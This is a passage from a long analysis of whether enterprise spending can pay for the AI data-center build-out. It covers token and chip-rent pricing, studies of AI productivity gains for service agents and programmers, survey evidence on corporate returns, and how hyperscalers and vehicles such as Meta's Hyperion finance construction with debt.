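Now suppose the team pays $20 per person plus token charges for Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A light user who sends 2 million tokens and receives 200,000 costs $32 a month. A heavy user who sends 50 million and receives 5 million costs $320. The team's bill rises to $6,080, and the ten heavy users account for more than half of it. If 20 of the light users start using agents as heavily, the bill nearly doubles again, to $11,840.

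Discounts for repeated inputs would lower these amounts, and a team of light users could save money if it had been paying for premium subscriptions.

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the quarter when metering began. Charges based on use made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The new prices don't account for the whole increase, because companies were also giving agents far more work. Sacra estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were paying roughly nine times what they had paid a year earlier.

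Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* states that some organizations, which it doesn't name, have already cut back because of usage costs. *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) describes two consulting firms' reports in which the main concern has shifted from whether AI works to whether organizations can keep paying for it. These cutbacks are not yet visible in the labs' totals. The ninefold increase among existing customers is possible even if quite a few companies cut their spending, as long as others raised theirs by more.

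More companies will soon face bills of this kind. Millward reports that Microsoft is preparing to turn on usage-based billing by default for some services in its Copilot plan for smaller businesses. Charging by usage should help the industry collect more from heavy users, but it also gives managers a bill to question every month.

### Why tokens get cheaper while chips cost more to rent

O'Niell advises against fixed token prices on the grounds that AI is getting cheaper. His colleagues Belt and Thomas report that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.96 in late 2025 to $2.64 in April 2026. Tokens can still get cheaper while chip rents rise, because the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour keeps increasing.

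The table illustrates this using the rents Belt and Thomas report, with made-up amounts of output and use.

| | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for one chip for an hour | $1.96 | $2.64 | up 35% |
| Tokens the chip produces in an hour | 1 million | 3 million | up 200% |
| Chip cost per million tokens | $1.96 | $0.88 | down 55% |
| Tokens the customer uses in a month | 100 million | 400 million | up 300% |
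| Chip cost of serving the customer | $196 | $352 | up 80% |

Better software and smaller models can both raise a chip's output. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 30. Sol matched Astra on a test of complex programming and, 孙 reports, cost about a fifth as much per task. A buyer who had signed a long contract at Astra's prices would have been overpaying within a month.

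The average price buyers pay per token may not fall when models get cheaper, because buyers may switch to better, more expensive ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as its Sonnet 5.5, so a company that moves its work from Sonnet to Fable pays more per token even if Anthropic never raises its prices.

The size of the increase in chip rents is less certain than its direction. Belt and Thomas write that the H100's rental price has risen about 2.2% a month since January 2025. That would be a rise of nearly 40% by April 2026, but they put the peak at only about 25% above the starting level. They also note that indexes can give quite different prices for the same chip on the same day. The April rent was still only a third of the roughly $8 an hour that an H100 cost in early 2024.

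Anthropic's accounts suggest that computing was still expensive in the summer. The company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multiyear contracts. In the same quarter, contract discounts and price cuts on new models lowered its revenue by about $600 million.

The ratio of revenue to computing and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Costs contributed more to the decline than the price cuts did, since the ratio would have fallen to 1.78 even without the cuts. Not all of the decline reflects higher rents, because the expense includes training new models.

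O'Niell's advice makes sense for a company that buys tokens, and Forrester likewise tells Anthropic's customers to resist long contracts. Flexibility also helps when a supplier starts competing with its customer. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers.

The advice would be wrong for a company that rents chips by the hour and runs its own models. If it had fixed its H100 rent at $1.96 an hour in late 2025, by April it would have been paying 26% less than the going rate. It would still need to keep the chips busy. Belt and Thomas cite an estimate that some companies' clusters are in use only 5% of the time. At that level of use, each hour of actual work costs about $53 at April's rent.

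Belt and Thomas expect sellers to introduce surge pricing, which would expose token buyers to a different risk. A contract that caps the price and passes on any cuts would protect buyers whether prices rise or fall, though a seller would presumably charge for that.

### What cheaper tokens do to the target

Falling token prices don't reduce the revenue that existing data centers need. BCG puts that revenue at $15 billion a year per gigawatt. With 420,000 chips in each gigawatt, every chip has to bring in about $4 for each hour of the year, whether it produces a few expensive tokens or many cheap ones.

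The table shows how much token use would have to grow for enterprise spending to rise from $200 billion to $1.8 trillion, under the simplifying assumption that companies spend all the money on tokens.

| Yearly fall in the average token price | Price in 2030 compared with 2026 | Tokens used in 2030 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9 times as many |
| 13% | 57% | 16 times as many |
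| 50% | 6% | 144 times as many |
| 80% | 0.2% | about 5,600 times as many |

A 13% annual fall in prices is roughly the pace implied by Anthropic's third quarter, when price cuts and discounts left its revenue about 3.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. At that pace, the growth in use that companies would need looks manageable. OpenAI has cut prices more aggressively. If prices fell 50% a year, companies would need to find 144 times as much work for AI as they give it now.

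Lower prices will create some of that demand, because companies can use AI for tasks that weren't worth the cost before. But if labs cut prices to take customers from each other without getting more tokens out of each chip, revenue per chip falls even when every chip is busy, while the data center's owner still needs the same $4 an hour.

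## Studies of what companies gain from AI

Companies will give AI many times more work only if enough of that work is worth paying for. AI creates value for a company when it lowers costs or brings in sales, and the company pays part of that value to the firms that sell it AI. If companies pay $1.8 trillion a year, AI has to create $3.6 trillion of value a year for them to keep half of it, or $7.2 trillion for them to keep three-quarters.

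The world outside China produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers. In the first case, AI would need to be worth 3.6% of output, or about 7% of all pay, and in the second, twice as much. Economic growth will make these shares somewhat smaller by 2030. But the calculation counts only payments to AI sellers. If companies spent another $1.8 trillion on retraining staff and reorganizing work, the first $3.6 trillion of value would only cover their costs.

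### Experiments on service agents and programmers

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service, where IDC expects AI spending to be highest relative to labor. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed replies. All the agents had less than a year in the job. Over four weeks in early 2024, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Ratings rose slightly, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

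The saving was small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them shortened a chat by 4.1%. The assistant also mainly helped agents identify the problem, which took only 36 seconds in an average chat of almost eight minutes. Even if it had identified every problem instantly, chats would have been less than 8% shorter.

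Agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment gained the most from the assistant. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers had to come back, possibly because these agents spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer.

An earlier study of technical support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much larger gains, averaging 14% to 15% overall and 34% for novices, as summarized in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Those conversations were longer and more complex than Alibaba's, so there was more for an assistant to speed up. With a 15% gain in output per worker, a company can do the same work with 13% less labor. To save 7% of all pay, companies would need gains of that size in a little over half of all paid work and would have to turn the whole gain into savings.

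The experiments on programmers cover more generations of tools. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarizes the earlier ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used newer tools in a follow-up to its early-2025 experiment.

| Tools | Developers and tasks | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early coding assistant | One small JavaScript task in a lab | 55.8% faster |
| Early coding assistants | 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company | 26% more tasks completed |
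| Early 2025 | 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects | 19% more time per task |
| Late 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 18% less time per task |
| Late 2025 | 47 newly recruited developers | 4% less time per task |

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster suggests that the tools improved a lot in less than a year, but the evidence is weak because METR's margins of error for both late-2025 groups include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

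METR began the second experiment in August 2025, before the release of the models that companies now pay for, so current tools may save considerably more time. But even large gains in programming would provide only part of the $3.6 trillion in value that AI has to create if companies keep half of it. If companies outside China employ 30 million developers at an average cost of $60,000, they spend $1.8 trillion on developers in total. Saving 18% of the developers' time would be worth about $320 billion. Saving half would be worth $900 billion, a quarter of the $3.6 trillion.

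### What executives report and company accounts show

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their companies. Three central banks and Macquarie University collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and 69% of the businesses said they used AI. But nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

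Executives in BCG's September 2026 survey expect far more. They expect to reduce their workforces by 10% to 15% by 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *AI is changing enterprises, and already driving value*). The table applies both expectations to the whole economy outside China.

| Expectation or requirement | Rough yearly value |
|---|---|
| Productivity up 1.4% in three years (Yotzov and colleagues) | $1.4 trillion |
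| Workforces down 10% to 15% by 2030 (Gibson) | $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion |
| Value needed if companies keep half | $3.6 trillion |
| Value needed if companies keep three-quarters | $7.2 trillion |

If the economists' respondents are right, the gain wouldn't cover the $1.8 trillion of payments and companies as a group would lose money on AI, whereas BCG's responses suggest that AI could probably pay for itself. BCG's survey is more recent and looks further ahead, and companies had started using many more AI agents by then. But BCG sells AI projects to the kind of company it surveys, and its respondents also expect to create new AI jobs, which would use up some of the savings. Neither group of respondents has yet made the cuts it expects.

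All these surveys rely on executives to judge what AI caused. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues put similar questions to nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). In a summary carried by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they say that asking directly is an advantage because sales and employment also change for many other reasons. But people can be badly wrong about AI's effects. The 16 developers AI slowed down had predicted it would make them 20% to 24% faster.

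Pidun, Job and colleagues (2026) scored more than 600 US public companies on their AI tools, their employees' AI skills and how widely they used AI. Their paper, *AI Talk Is Cheap. Value Creation Is Rare*, was written for the BCG Institute, which also produced the $2.6 trillion estimate. Only 6% of the companies qualified as leaders. Over three years, the leaders' shareholder returns were 9.3 percentage points above the median, after adjustment for industry. Returns in the next tier down, which BCG calls "active", were only 0.6 points above it.

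Pidun and colleagues attribute the leaders' advantage to faster sales growth and wider profit margins, not to investors' enthusiasm for AI stocks. That is better evidence than a survey, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth. The leading group has only about 40 companies, and a company that is already growing fast can more easily afford AI specialists. BCG's examples of leaders also include IBM and Salesforce, which sell AI products. Comparing companies within the same industry doesn't fix this, because a software company can outperform its rivals by selling AI rather than using it well.

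The leaders also increased their staff faster than the median company. BCG found that only 10% of them mainly used AI to do the same work at lower cost, while 59% used it to get more out of each employee and expand. Some of the extra sales presumably came from competitors, and not all companies can gain sales that way at once.

McKinsey's annual survey also finds stronger results for workers than for companies. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 80% of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity. The share whose organizations were scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share who called AI's impact significant and attributed at least 5% of operating profit to it stayed about the same.

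### Why faster work may not raise profit

BCG found in 2026 that 42% of frontline employees who regularly use AI say it saves them at least one workday every week. That is at least 20% of a normal working week, far more than the 1.4% productivity gain executives expect. Part of the gap may be exaggeration, but much of it is probably saved time that companies haven't turned into revenue or lower costs.

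*How CIOs Can Prove the Value of Technology* (Nalgirkar, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), also from BCG, uses the term "value leakage" for cases where the technology works but managers don't close the old process or reassign the people. It describes one software company that avoided the problem by training its engineers and redesigning how teams worked. The company shipped about 25% more features with the same engineering staff, though the article doesn't report how much customers paid for them.

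When AI speeds up one step, work can also pile up at the next. A programmer using agents may look more productive because they finish three changes in the time one used to take, but a colleague still has to check all three. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who warns that AI can produce "large amounts of garbage and burden other developers".

This makes counts of output hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at Microsoft completed more code changes after adopting coding agents, and that the increase lasted. That is useful evidence that people get more done with recent tools. But a developer can split one change into three, and a company earns nothing from a feature that no customer wants. Poor measurement can also hide benefits. Alibaba's customers were slightly happier with the service they received,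 but the cost per chat doesn't reflect that.

Reorganization takes time and money. In the 1980s, companies bought many computers with little visible effect on productivity. Nalgirkar and colleagues argue that the gains came only after companies redesigned their work and retrained people. BCG's rule of thumb is that technology takes about 10% of the effort in an AI project, data and algorithms 20%, and people and processes 70%. The rule describes effort, not money, but given that split, assuming another $1.8 trillion for reorganization does not seem extravagant.

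Uneven use lowers the average gain further. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and 18% of the Alibaba agents who had the assistant never used it. Use also varies across companies. In the study by Pidun and colleagues, revenue per employee grew 4 percentage points faster each year at the leaders than at the least advanced companies. If only 6% of companies get that benefit, and all companies are the same size, average growth rises by about 0.24 points a year. After five years the total would be about 1.2%, much too little to support the required spending.

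Nalgirkar and colleagues found that technology spending has stayed roughly flat as a share of company revenue for 15 years, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of showing returns. IDC already forecasts that technology spending will grow by about 15% a year, much faster than most companies' sales, and BCG's scenario requires still more spending. To meet it, companies would have to spend a larger share of their revenue on technology before most of them have seen the gains in their accounts.

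### BCG's own findings on who gains

A year before BCG estimated what companies must pay for AI infrastructure, its report *The Widening AI Value Gap* (Apotheker, Beauchene and colleagues, 2025) found that 5% of about 1,250 companies were generating substantial value from AI. Another 35% were expanding their use of AI and seeing some returns, and the other 60% had gained little or nothing from their investment.

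BCG sorted the companies by a score covering 41 aspects of how they use AI, so the 5% is not simply the share whose profits passed some threshold. Bedard and Beauchene (2026) write in *AI Transformation Is a Workforce Transformation* that the top group has increased revenue or cash flow and significantly improved how work is done. The companies reported their own gains, and respondents often answered only for the part of the business they knew best.

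By September 2026, BCG's headline finding, in *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026), was that almost 50% of companies were generating value with AI. That figure includes companies that are still scaling up, whereas the 5% from a year earlier doesn't. Le Monde Informatique's *près de la moitié des entreprises commencent à générer de la valeur* contrasts the two figures, so the number of successful companies appears to have grown tenfold. The table uses the same groups for every year.

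| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future-built" companies, with substantial value | 4% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Companies scaling up, with some value | 22% | 35% | 41% |
| Companies with little or no value | 74% | 60% | 51% |

Measured consistently, the share of companies getting at least some value from AI rose from 40% to about 49%, which was slower progress than in the previous year. The top group grew by half but is still small.

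Reported spending rose much faster. Le Monde Informatique reports that AI spending rose from 1.7% of revenue at the end of 2025 to 3.3% in 2026, while Gibson reports a rise from 1% to 3.5%. If the world's 500 largest companies all spent 3.3%, they would already be spending more than $1.3 trillion a year, so most of this money probably never reaches AI sellers, and the same is probably true of the earlier 1.7%. More than 80% of the reported spending comes from outside IT budgets, which helps to explain why AI is still only 5% of technology spending.

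A company's gains have to cover all of its AI spending, not just the part that goes to AI sellers. Le Fil IA's *Les entreprises ont doublé leurs investissements IA en un an* (2026) reports that half of the companies in BCG's study have cut costs by 2% to 3%. Le Fil IA is an automated service that summarized an article from the newspaper La Tribune, so the figure may be unreliable. If it is right, a company with $100 of revenue and $90 of costs that spent $3.30 on AI would save between $1.80 and $2.70 a year. It could still gain overall if the spending also increased sales, or if the savings continued for years after the spending stopped.

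Meeting BCG's requirement depends on spending by companies that don't yet gain much from AI. In its scenario, AI takes about a quarter of technology budgets. If only the 49% of companies that get at least some value from AI paid, they would have to spend about half of their technology budgets on it, assuming they are the same size as the others. If only the future-built companies paid, the $1.8 trillion would be about three times their entire technology budgets. The laggards may well catch up. Those in the 2025 survey expected AI to cut costs by 9.6% of revenue by 2028 in the areas where they used it, but had so far achieved 2%.

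### The cost of falling behind

Estrada reports that some strategic benefits of AI don't fit easily into standard calculations of return on investment, so O'Niell wants companies to count what they lose by falling behind. A bank that waits for proof may lose customers to a rival with faster service, and by the time the loss shows up in its accounts, the rival may have years of experience with AI. In its 2025 report, BCG similarly argues that the leading companies reinvest their early gains and pull further ahead.

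Estrada agrees that falling behind can be a legitimate concern, but doesn't think it can replace a business case. A company can use that fear to justify a project of any size. O'Niell's argument is much stronger once the company estimates how much it would lose.

Suppose several similar insurers each have revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million. Each could buy AI for $2 million a year and reduce its other costs by $6 million. If all of them buy it, competition forces each to pass its net saving of $4 million on to customers.

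| | Nobody uses AI | Only this insurer uses it | All insurers use it | Only the rivals use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $100 million | $96 million | $96 million |
| Costs other than AI | $90 million | $84 million | $84 million | $90 million |
| Payments for AI | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Profit | $10 million | $14 million | $10 million | $6 million |

Once its rivals have adopted AI, the insurer should adopt it too, because its profit would otherwise be $6 million instead of $10 million. The business case should include this $4 million cost of falling behind. But if AI cost more than $6 million a year, the insurer would do better without it, however worried its managers were.

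There is little evidence that companies are already being hurt by falling behind on AI. Pidun and colleagues found that the least advanced companies' returns were only 1.7 percentage points below the median over three years, and that the "active" companies' returns were barely above it. They also note that any company can now buy the same AI tools from the same vendors. Since O'Niell expects prices to keep falling, a company that waits a year should be able to buy better tools for less. Skills are harder to catch up on. At the leaders, 13% of employees have AI-related skills, compared with 1% at the laggards. The fear of falling behind is therefore a better reason to train people than to buy more tokens, but money spent on training doesn't pay for data centers.

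Other BCG colleagues seem closer to Estrada's position than to O'Niell's. Nalgirkar and colleagues recommend approving strategic technology spending only after managers have agreed how the gains will appear in the accounts, for example as a smaller budget or fewer positions. They also call some innovation spending "table stakes", meaning that a company needs it to stay current but won't gain a lasting advantage from it.

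### Who keeps the value

When every insurer uses AI, each pays $2 million a year for it and makes the same profit as before. AI creates $6 million of value per insurer, but policyholders receive $4 million of that and AI sellers receive the other $2 million. The AI industry could collect its $1.8 trillion even if its business customers gained nothing as a group. Estrada raises this possibility when she asks whether companies will capture enough of the economic value to justify the spending.

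Once all the insurers depend on AI, a seller without competitors could raise its price from $2 million to nearly $6 million before they stopped using it. But AI sellers do have competitors, and many companies already move work between Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can also use AI to avoid paying for other software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. If the law firm in the example did this, it would pay the AI lab directly and save some of the $40 that the software company used to keep.

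Some spending might create no value. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, each has to pay to keep up with the other, and the outcome may be the same as it would have been without AI. The same can happen when companies use AI-written advertisements to compete for a fixed number of customers. So $1.8 trillion of payments doesn't strictly require $3.6 trillion of value, at least while companies worry more about the consequences of stopping than about the cost.

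But competition also gives companies a strong reason to cut their AI bills. An insurer that switched to a cheaper model and paid $1 million instead of $2 million would earn an extra $1 million, until its rivals did the same and insurance prices fell. Companies that buy AI only to keep up with competitors will look for the cheapest model that does the job, and data center owners would then have to find other customers for the unused capacity.

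## How the construction is financed, and who loses if revenue falls short

Customers don't yet pay enough to cover the data centers now under construction, so banks finance them by lending to developers, or hyperscalers spend their own cash. Developers repay the banks later with revenue from customers who buy AI products. A developer can't build without financing, and if it builds but gets too few customers, it still owes the debt on the finished data center.

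Estrada reports that BCG considers the AI build-out more resilient than past infrastructure booms, partly because hyperscalers have financed much of it from cash flow rather than debt. O'Niell told her to watch for a sustained shift toward debt, which would signal greater risk, and whether computing capacity earns enough revenue once it is running.

The one-gigawatt site from the earlier example shows why the source of the money matters. It costs $41 billion and needs about $11 billion of revenue in its first year. Suppose it brings in 30% less, or $7.7 billion, and that electricity costs $0.6 billion either way. The table assumes that lenders charge 8% interest and are repaid in equal parts over five years.

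| Share of the cost that the owner borrowed | Owed to lenders in first year | Cash left with $11 billion of revenue | Cash left with $7.7 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10.4 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 40% | $4.6 billion | $5.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 90% | $10.3 billion | $0.1 billion | –$3.2 billion |

The owner with no debt still does badly, because the equipment and buildings lose $6.25 billion of value in the year and the return is only about 2%. But it has no lenders to repay, so it can wait for conditions to improve. The owner that borrowed 90% can't pay its lenders. BCG's reasoning is therefore sound, as long as cash is paying for most of the construction.

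### Cash flow and debt in 2026

Cash paid for most of the construction through 2024, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by Stefan Hepp, who teaches there. The five big hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024. They issued about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026.

Borrowing rose because construction spending grew faster than the companies' earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the five companies spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and over four times as much in 2025. Their spending is projected to reach $800 billion or more in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

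EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that S&P forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for each of the same five companies and for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. It generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 while capital spending growth slows, so the recovery depends on customers paying much more.

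*The economics of the AI boom*, an analysis on a personal website, estimates that the 2026 build-out costs $786 billion, with about 60% still coming from the companies' own cash, 22% from corporate bonds, and 18% from private credit and separate companies that borrow on their behalf. The split is rough, but if it is about right, BCG can fairly say that cash has financed "much" of the investment. Even so, the shift that O'Niell warned about is already under way. Debt has risen for two years, and S&P forecasts at least two more years of weak cash flow, which seems long enough to call sustained.

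Borrowing by other companies is growing too. Morgan Stanley estimates that AI-linked debt issuance worldwide could reach $570 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 amount, according to XTB's *Will massive AI investments bring dark clouds over Wall Street?*

These figures also leave out obligations that companies don't report as debt. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Moody's, another rating agency, found hyperscalers had signed about $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. The off-balance-sheet leases alone exceed the roughly $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds that Chicago Booth counts. A lease is more flexible than a bond if the tenant can leave early, but while it runs, the tenant has to pay rent whether or not AI earns anything.

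Even rating agencies may not know about some promises of financial support. Mark Habib, S&P's head of digital infrastructure, said in October that a hyperscaler may in effect guarantee a large development or back a smaller AI company. EconoTimes reports that some of the resulting obligations may not appear in company disclosures or in the deals S&P rates. Habib had no estimate of their size.

### Why the largest companies could absorb a shortfall

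Four of the five big hyperscalers are far from financial trouble. Their advertising, online shopping and software businesses are very profitable and would keep bringing in cash if AI revenue fell short. Their free cash flow is also negative largely by choice. A company that stopped ordering chips would soon have cash to spare, though it would still owe rent on the leases it had signed.

The hyperscalers' credit is also strong. In February, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its top rating, Amazon AA and Meta AA-, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Data Centers* (2026). Most of the bonds that hyperscalers issued in 2025 mature in more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. One bad year therefore wouldn't force these companies to refinance most of that debt at whatever rate lenders demanded.

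Defenders of the build-out also argue, in Van Nieuwerburgh's summary, that developers build for tenants who have already signed long leases, that few data centers stand empty, and that if one tenant disappeared, others would want the space.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI computing capacity ahead of revenue growth. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and investors arranged much of the money before its revenue took off. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing.

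The defense is weaker for companies outside the top four. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, in July because of the company's heavy AI spending and uncertain path to profit, according to 杨 in *标普全球警告：美国科技巨头AI相关负债或超已知规模*. CoreWeave was rated four steps below investment grade in February. Both companies depend on a few large customers, and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity under OpenAI's Stargate program.

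Contracts determine who bears the loss if demand falls short, but they can't create demand. The argument that someone else will take the space holds if one tenant fails when space is scarce. But if AI revenue disappointed everywhere, every landlord would be looking for new tenants at the same time.

BCG's claim therefore fits the richest hyperscalers in 2026, but it describes the industry as a whole as it was two years earlier.

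### One deal in detail: Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana, shows how a company can get a data center without borrowing for it directly. Meta began construction in December 2024 as the only owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion. Meta and the funds now own it through a joint venture.

The venture, Beignet, is a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single project so that its debts stay separate from those of its owners. If Beignet went bankrupt, its lenders could take the data center, but they could claim from Meta only what it had promised in its contracts. Most of the terms in the table come from Van Nieuwerburgh.

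| Role | Who | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | About $3.1 billion of equity |
| Borrower | Beignet | $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest, due by 2049 |
| Lenders | Bond investors, chiefly Pimco | Pimco bought nearly $18 billion |
| Builder | Meta | Pays for delays and cost overruns |
| Tenant | Meta | Five four-year leases in a row, from 2029 to 2049 |
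| Guarantor | Meta | Covers any shortfall below an agreed value if it leaves |

Meta is neither the borrower nor a lender, but its rent will repay the bonds. It can leave whenever a four-year lease ends. Beignet would then sell the site, and Meta would pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum. For example, if Meta left in 2037, when the minimum was $18 billion, and the site sold for $10 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. The contract sets the minimum high enough to repay the bonds, so the lenders rely on Meta even if it leaves.

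Almost none of this appears on Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, Meta doesn't have to record the later leases, because it isn't likely enough to renew them, or the guarantee, because it isn't likely enough to leave. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum", since Meta will have to either renew or leave. Meta has done nothing improper.

Keeping the debt separate costs Meta $5.7 billion in extra interest, because Beignet pays about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would on its own bonds and Meta covers the difference through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it as a fast-growing software company, and a balance sheet full of buildings and debt would make it look more like a utility.

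The $30 billion appears to cover only the building and its power supply. At Van Nieuwerburgh's average prices, those would cost about $27 billion for a campus this size, and the computing equipment would cost nearly $58 billion more. He writes that hyperscalers generally pay for equipment with their own cash and let outside lenders finance the buildings. This division is sensible because lenders get the part that lasts longest, but it concentrates debt on the buildings. Bonds cover 90% of Hyperion's value, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital, measured by book value, at the end of 2025.

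At Hyperion, Beignet is expected to have only $1.12 of income for every $1 of debt payments, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). If that income fell by 11%, Beignet would have nothing to spare. Weak demand for AI wouldn't reduce the income during a lease, however, because Meta owes the rent regardless.

The lenders are mainly exposed to Meta. In 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, meaning it might lower the company's rating. It did the same for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a vehicle that raised $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in Texas. An investor who bought both vehicles' bonds to spread the risk would have claims on buildings in two states, but both investments would still depend on Meta.

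BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". They weaken BCG's comparison between cash and debt, because counting only Meta's own borrowing misses $27 billion at this one site.

### How lenders became warier in autumn 2026

The first sign came in September, when the AI industry suddenly issued much less new debt. Wallstreetcn, the financial news site that published 杨's article, reported the drop in early October, along with Morgan Stanley's view that issuance might rebound by the end of the year.

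CoreWeave's bonds then fell sharply in price. The ones it issued in June pay 9.675% a year, but by mid-October their yield had reached about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield is the return a new buyer gets, and it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave's payments on the June bonds stay the same, but if it had to offer 15% on new ones, it would pay an extra $53 million a year in interest on each $1 billion borrowed. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June.

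Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) called the fall in the company's shares and bonds "one of the deepest crises of investor confidence yet" in the AI build-out. CoreWeave's chief executive had tried to reassure investors by pointing to its large backlog of orders, but they kept selling, perhaps because a backlog brings in revenue only if the customers pay.

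Other risky borrowers felt some of the effect. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that a fund tracking American high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with weak credit ratings, had lost money for the year. The average yield on such bonds reached 8.41%, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That is still far below CoreWeave's 15%, so investors were worried about CoreWeave in particular and not just about weak companies. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, describe CoreWeave as an early warning for AI investments generally.

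*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of CoreWeave's debt costs about 7% because it is backed by contracts with highly rated customers. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which have no such backing, wanted 15% to 16%. The gap suggests that lenders trusted CoreWeave's existing contracts but doubted the ones it would need next.

Oracle's clearest sign of strain is its July downgrade. One more step down would end its investment-grade status and force some funds to sell its bonds, because their rules forbid them to hold anything riskier. Pimco put $10 billion into an Oracle data center in April. By late October it had sold about half of that stake and half of its Hyperion bonds, at a profit, Schmedders reports. Bond prices later fell as companies issued enormous amounts of new debt. Companies could still borrow, but they had to offer investors better terms.

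Higher borrowing costs also raise the amount that customers must eventually pay. If investors in the one-gigawatt site wanted 15% a year instead of 10%, its first-year revenue target would rise from $11 billion to about $13 billion.

S&P was less worried than bond investors. Habib said on October 19 that the agency saw no major gap between bond prices and its ratings that would force a change, EconoTimes reports. Rating agencies look further ahead than bond traders do, so both could be right.

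By mid-November, companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value since June. Their shares rallied at the end of the month, but Schmedders, a finance professor, argued on December 3 that the rally had not resolved the risks in the debt. It is unclear whether borrowing costs had fallen by then. Share prices are a poor guide to lenders' risk, because shareholders' gains have no cap if AI succeeds, while lenders at best get their money back with interest.

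### Railroads, telecommunications and AI

BCG's claim covers past booms as well as this one. The investment shares in the table are Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, and 许 reports the historical ones in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

| Boom in the United States | Average yearly investment as a share of GDP | Main sources of money | Life of the main assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.2% | Bonds and shares | Decades |
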